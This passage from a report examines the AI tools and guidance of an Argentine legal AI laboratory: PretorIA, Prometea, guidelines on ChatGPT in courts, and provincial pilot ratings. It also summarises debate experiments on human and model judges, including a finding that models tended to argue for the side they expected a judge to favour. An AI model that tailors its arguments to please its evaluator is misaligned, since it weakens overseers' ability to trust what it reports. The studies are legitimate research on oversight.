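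### Privacy and transparency

Saavedra and Upegui looked for harm to people's rights and found little. PretorIA gives the court no personal data that it did not already receive, and Colombian law lets courts process such data without consent. The software sorts texts and does not need the parties' names. It therefore differs greatly from risk-scoring programs such as COMPAS, whose scores are new information about a person and may be hard for a judge to understand. They also saw no direct effect on the parties' legal rights, since nobody has a right to a review.

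Treating personal details as incidental to the system is harder to accept in health cases. A claimant's medical condition was among the details PretorIA labelled, and a database that staff can search by illness is more revealing than a stack of paper files. The processing may be lawful, but the court would still need to control who can run such searches and for what purpose.

They were also mostly favourable on transparency. They thought PretorIA would not make the selection any more secret than it already was, and that publishing the labels would give outsiders some idea of what the court looks for. The court promised to release the source code, tutorials and manuals. In 2020 it told Dejusticia that the tool was open source but the code was not yet available because the provider had not delivered it.

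### After 2020

When Saavedra and Upegui finished their research in December 2020, the court had not yet deployed PretorIA and expected to do so in 2021 at the earliest. It is unclear whether the court ever used it in its daily work. Sierra Cadena describes a system installed at the court, with engineers to run it, so PretorIA was probably at least installed. But he doesn't say when it started running or how many rulings it processed. He reports that the court received 633,463 tutelas in 2022 and selected 407 for review, but doesn't say whether PretorIA was used to choose them.

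In July 2026 an article in the Universidad del Rosario's magazine still described PretorIA in the present tense. It quotes the law dean, Erick Rincón Cárdenas, as saying that PretorIA selects cases by the judge's criteria but only supports an administrative step. This is weak reassurance, because the court has held that selection is part of judging, not an administrative act. The article also treats PretorIA as Prometea under a new name, a confusion Dejusticia had tried to clear up five years earlier.

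It also gives no usage figures, although it notes that none are public for Fiscal Watson, an IBM program that Colombia's national prosecutors began to install in 2017. The university helped build PretorIA, so it would be well placed to report any results. There is also no sign that the court has released the source code. The court may be using PretorIA on health cases without publicizing it, or it may have stopped using it years ago.

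Colombia's Constitutional Court returned to the subject of AI in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, but that ruling concerned a judge's use of ChatGPT in a tutela.

In a second Colombian project, in December 2020, the laboratory and the university built two prototypes for the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. One dealt with disputes over similar trademarks and the other with the disqualification of members of congress. Both were closer to Prometea than PretorIA was, since they helped the user complete a model judgment, in about seven minutes for trademarks and eight and a half for disqualifications. According to Sierra Cadena, the Council did not implement them because money was short and its other judges lacked the will. He blames a legal culture attached to manual work. The judges may also have had doubts about drafting judgments this way, but he does not record their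 reasons.

### The Inter-American Court of Human Rights

The Inter-American Court, based in Costa Rica, hears human rights cases against states in the Americas and gives advisory opinions on how to interpret human rights treaties. When it receives a request for an opinion, it must notify the 35 member states of the Organization of American States and associated bodies. According to the laboratory's website, as Saavedra and Upegui quote it, this used to take two or three full working days.

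Corvalán says Prometea produces more than 100 of these notifications in under two minutes, in the court's four official languages. He says it also drafts a resolution in four minutes instead of at least an hour, and searches the court's earlier judgments in less than two minutes.

It is unclear whether the court has confirmed any of this, or whether it used Prometea regularly or only tried it. On the OAS website, Saavedra and Upegui found only a presentation that Corvalán gave to the OAS Permanent Council on 22 August 2018, at Argentina's request. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the court is a separate institution and its records need not appear on that site.

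The figure for notifications is easy to believe, since ordinary office software could do much of this work with templates. The benefit would be small, because requests for advisory opinions are rare. The claim about case law is more ambitious. Corvalán calls the two-minute search a "complete investigation", but he gives no figure for how many relevant judgments it misses.

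## Books, studies of generative AI and positions on regulation

The laboratory's members build software and have also written a good deal about how courts and governments should use it. Their largest work is *Tratado de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (Corvalán, 2021), a treatise on AI and law for La Ley, a legal publisher owned by Thomson Reuters. Corvalán brought together more than 30 contributors for the second volume alone, which covers the courts, public administration and tax, and criminal law, with chapters ranging from automated court orders to cybercrime.

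The treatise is partly a reference work and partly a showcase. It has a chapter on the risk-scoring program COMPAS and infographics on how people can trace and audit PretorIA. One contributor, Luis Cevasco, ran the city prosecutors' office while Corvalán's team was developing Prometea. A second edition, out by April 2024, contains the laboratory's guide to ChatGPT in the courts. The guide continues an argument about black boxes that Corvalán began in 2017.

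### No black boxes where rights are at stake

In the 2017 article that introduced Prometea, Corvalán describes an imaginary dispute over a debt of 20,000 pesos. The judge rules that the defendant owes nothing and says he analysed various factors, but does not explain how he weighed them. Corvalán calls this a typical arbitrary judgment and holds software that affects fundamental rights to the same standard. He thinks COMPAS fails it. ProPublica had found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so, and the company behind COMPAS did not publish its calculations. Corvalán concludes that courts cannot yet use AI to help decide who gets parole.

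He wanted regulation to adopt a version of the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under his version, nobody should use an AI system that affects health, liberty, equality or security if it has closed source code, works as a black box, leaves no trace of its steps, cannot be switched off safely, or relies on discriminatory distinctions.

Another of Corvalán's principles, the "impartiality of the validator", is that people who design, train or develop an algorithm must not take part in validating it, and that the law should oblige public authorities to step in. This is awkward for his own work, because the known accuracy tests of Prometea all come from its makers or the office that used it. He limits the principle to systems that affect life, safety, liberty and health, so he could argue that it does not cover a tool for drafting housing opinions, although housing is a serious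 matter for a homeless family.

Corvalán also argues that access to AI becomes a right when the technology serves other rights, for example when a voice assistant helps a person with a disability deal with a public office. He cites Argentina's telecommunications law, which declares information technology to be of public interest and refers to a human right to communications. The law gives his argument limited support, because guaranteeing a connection does not oblige the state to offer any particular service over it. His demand for "maximum access" is stronger. He says that when the state designs or uses AI, it must disclose how the system processes information, and that developers cannot invoke trade secrecy where human dignity is at stake.

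Corvalán thinks the state should build AI as well as regulate it. In an undated text about presenting Prometea to the Organization of American States, he says the system was developed entirely within a public body. "Entirely" may be an exaggeration, since a private company built Prometea according to the Oxford survey. He wants other public bodies to automate their routine work, provided they cut no jobs, retrain their staff and require human supervision.

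### Making room for ChatGPT

ChatGPT fails at least two of the 2017 conditions, because its code is closed and nobody can trace its steps. But Corvalán did not rule out its use. In *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa*, a 2023 guide for judges and court staff, Corvalán and Sánchez Caparrós accept that large language models deepen the black-box problem. Users do not know which data the company used for training or which restrictions it added afterwards, and nobody can trace how the model gets from data to an answer. They conclude that a judge may not delegate a decision to such a model, because courts have to give reasons for their decisions. Staff may use it as an assistant, but must treat whatever it writes as a draft.

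Corvalán's position changed between 2017 and 2023. He first held that black-box systems should not be used where people's rights were at stake, but later held that a person should stay in charge of them. He could argue that he meant the earlier rule for software that scores or decides, and that a drafting aid does neither.

The guide's own list of uses makes that reply hard to defend. Its 16 general uses and nine specific ones include translation and summaries, but also weighing legal principles in a particular case and assessing the evidence. The summary of the guide in *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and Chumbita, 2024) includes a sample instruction for ChatGPT to compare three witnesses' statements and put their contradictions in a table. A judge who works from that table still makes the decision, but the software has influenced which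 contradictions the judge looks at.

Most of the advice is sensible. Courts should remove personal data before uploading anything, find out how much their staff know about the tools, train them, and have a subject expert edit every draft. As a warning, Corvalán and Sánchez Caparrós use *Mata v. Avianca*, the American case in which lawyers cited nonexistent precedents from ChatGPT. The guide contradicts itself on one point. Its list of uses begins with looking up existing law and case law, but it later explains that these models are not designed to work as search engines and may give outdated or false information.

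The guide builds on tests the laboratory ran for *ChatGPT vs GPT-4* (Corvalán, Estevez and colleagues, 2023), an 85-page book. The laboratory concluded that such models are often "imperfect by design", meaning that companies release them with known defects and let society adapt. Elsa Estevez, one of the book's directors, is apparently the Estevez who co-wrote the Inter-American Development Bank's report on Prometea, so that report may be less independent of the laboratory than it looks.

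Newer models have made parts of this work outdated. The guide describes systems that often fail at logical reasoning and, in ChatGPT's case, have no information from after a certain date. Current models reason far better and can search the web. They still produce false information, though less often, and they are still black boxes.

### Trials in the provincial courts

The laboratory and JUFEJUS, the board of Argentina's provincial high courts, have also measured how much generative AI helps court staff. They began with 29 tests in seven judiciaries, from Tierra del Fuego to Misiones. In their 2025 report on a later pilot, they give the results of these tests as an "efficiency" of 77% for highly complex tasks, 38% for medium ones and 28% for simple ones. Efficiency here seems to mean the share of working time saved.

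Their example is listing the grounds of an appeal on constitutional questions, which took 25 minutes by hand and two and a half with AI. They do not say whether the shorter time includes checking the list. To check that the model had not missed a ground, somebody would have to read the appeal, which probably took most of the original 25 minutes. The averages are also fragile, since 29 tests across three levels of difficulty is only about ten per level.

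In the much bigger pilot, volunteers including judges, secretaries and administrative staff recorded 2,845 interactions in 1,007 spreadsheets. They used ChatGPT (versions 3.5, 4 and 4o), Gemini (1 and Ultra) and Microsoft's Copilot, and rated each result from 1 to 5 for the time it saved and its quality.

| Tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
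| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

UBA-IALAB and JUFEJUS call the ratings highly positive, with averages above 4 for every task. This can only be true of the time ratings, because no tool reached 4 for quality. The staff found the tools fast but the answers only fairly good. Several reported that the tools misinterpreted legal documents and said the time saved depended on how much checking an answer needed.

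Ratings by volunteers are also a weak measure of quality, because a clerk who overlooks a false citation will give the answer a high mark. The organisers could have asked a second lawyer to grade a sample of the documents without knowing which ones came from AI, and then counted the errors in each group.

Drafting made up 30.7% of the interactions and analysis 17.3%. Another 11.7%, more than 300 interactions, were searches for information. The guide had warned against this use, although some of these searches may have been within a document that the user supplied. All the models in the pilot are old by late 2026 standards. GPT-4o and Gemini Ultra scored better than their predecessors, so the same staff would probably rate the quality of today's models higher. However, better models would not make the ratings more reliable, and a reviewer may check less carefully once errors become rare.

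### How well people and models judge

The laboratory's advice on generative AI depends on people noticing when the model is wrong. FAIR, a group within the laboratory, has run experiments relevant to this. The group's lead author is María Victoria Carro, who also works at the University of Genoa.

The most relevant study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It tests debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

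In five experiments with 507 judges, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true or false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was true in some runs and false in others, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the judges did not become more accurate.

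A prosecutor who reads a finished draft from ChatGPT is closer to the second situation than to the first. The comparison is imperfect because the prosecutor knows the law and has the case file, and the model has not been instructed to defend a false answer. But it suggests that a court might catch more errors by having a second model argue against each draft. The laboratory's guide already includes a similar method, a "super prompt" that makes ChatGPT play three experts who reach a joint conclusion and then three more who attack it.

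The results for debate are weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a question with two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. The best result for people, 65.3%, came from groups that combined their answers by weighted voting.

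Debate helped the model judges less than the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models started with high accuracy, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. Still, a court that replaced its human reviewer with a second model could not count on the same improvement.

Corvalán did not co-write that paper, but he did co-write an earlier debate study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). It used moral and other contested questions, which have no agreed answer. The researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 questions, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They had to drop 155 questions because at least one model's views were inconsistent. This finding was a by-product of the study, but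 it may matter more to a court than the main findings. If rewording a question can change the answer, two people with the same case might get different drafts because their lawyers write differently.

On the remaining 145 questions, models argued more persuasively for the side they had favoured at the start. However, another model that compared the arguments in pairs preferred those that went against the view of the model that wrote them. Models also tended to pick the side they expected the judge to like. All the judges were models, so the study does not show what would persuade a person, and "belief" here means little more than giving the same answer repeatedly.

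*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models for false causal inference, using 1,000 lists of imaginary patients. In each list, patients who took a treatment recovered exactly as often as those who did not, for example 40 out of 100 in both groups. The models rated how effective the treatment was, from 0 (not effective) to 100. The average rating was 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, which never answered 0.

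Carro and colleagues go too far in taking this as support for the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it. People make the same mistake in the same task, and psychologists do not conclude that people have no grasp of causes. The study also had no human comparison group, and the researchers note that models may simply avoid the ends of a scale. All three models are now out of date, and a model that counts the four groups of patients before answering would probably do much better. The result is still a fair warning about the generation of models that Argentine courts were trying out in 2024.

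Corvalán also co-wrote *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging such tests. It breaks an evaluation down into parts that a regulator can check one by one, including the exact version of the system, the size and origin of the test data, what counts as a good answer, who graded the answers, and the baseline for comparison. The framework is descriptive and has few new ideas, but it would help an official who has to read a supplier's claims. Prometea's 96% figure would do badly under it because several of these details are missing.

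### What traceability could still mean

In 2017, Corvalán demanded that AI systems explain, step by step, the technical operations they perform from beginning to end. Generative models cannot meet that demand as he worded it. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model reached the answer.

His example of the debt points to a less strict standard, because the judge's fault was that he gave no reasons, and nobody expected a record of what went on in his brain. A ChatGPT draft can give full reasons, and a prosecutor can check each one against the file and the law. If the office also stores the instructions, the model version and the prosecutor's changes, people can trace the legal opinion even though they cannot trace the model. The Buenos Aires prosecutors' method partly achieves this, because ChatGPT picks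 from a catalogue of templates.

This standard would miss systematic bias, such as a model slightly favouring the city over its residents. Each draft might give respectable reasons, so finding the bias would take statistical tests on hundreds of drafts, by people who have access to them and no stake in the result. Corvalán's impartial validator is therefore more necessary for ChatGPT than it was for Prometea, whose keywords a lawyer could at least read.

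CIPPEC found in an April 2026 paper that the gap in Argentine courts is institutional, not technological. Much of the laboratory's own advice is consistent with this, since the institution is responsible for training, data protection and regular monitoring. The 2017 principles put more weight on properties of the software such as traceability, which does little good if nobody in the office examines the traces. But CIPPEC draws the contrast a little too sharply. Prometea was hard to extend because of how it worked, and in the pilot the same court system rated the newer models higher than the older ones.

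The idea of the state as a builder has also weakened. A prosecutors' office that relies on a commercial model cannot inspect it, so it cannot give citizens the maximum access that Corvalán called for. Running an open model on the office's own servers would partly solve the problem by giving the office control of the data and the version, but the model would still be a black box.

In 2017 Corvalán wanted binding regulation, with public authorities taking part in validation by law. His later work with the courts has relied on softer measures. The next phase of the pilot was to produce guidelines on generative AI and AI agents, and a model *acordada*, an internal regulation that a high court issues for its own judges and staff. A high court can adopt one without waiting for Congress, so this is a practical route, but an *acordada* would not bind ministries or software companies. It is unclear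 whether Corvalán still wants the 2017 conditions in legislation, or how he would apply them to generative models.

### Traces in official documents

There is some evidence that the laboratory's texts have reached the courts. The judiciary of Tierra del Fuego put the summary of the ChatGPT guide on its website, and the judiciary of Mendoza did the same with the pilot report. But both provinces were already partners in the laboratory's work. They had taken part in the earlier tests, and Mendoza's judicial innovation laboratory helped organise the pilot. Argentina's Ministry of Justice also collaborated, through its national programme on AI in the justice system.

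It is unclear whether any high court has adopted the model *acordada*. It is also unclear whether the AI rules that Argentine prosecutors' offices issued in 2025 and 2026 cite the laboratory, or whether Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it in ruling T-323 of 2024, on a judge's use of ChatGPT. Similar wording would not be enough to show the laboratory's influence, because most guidelines on AI in the courts call for human control and the protection of personal data.
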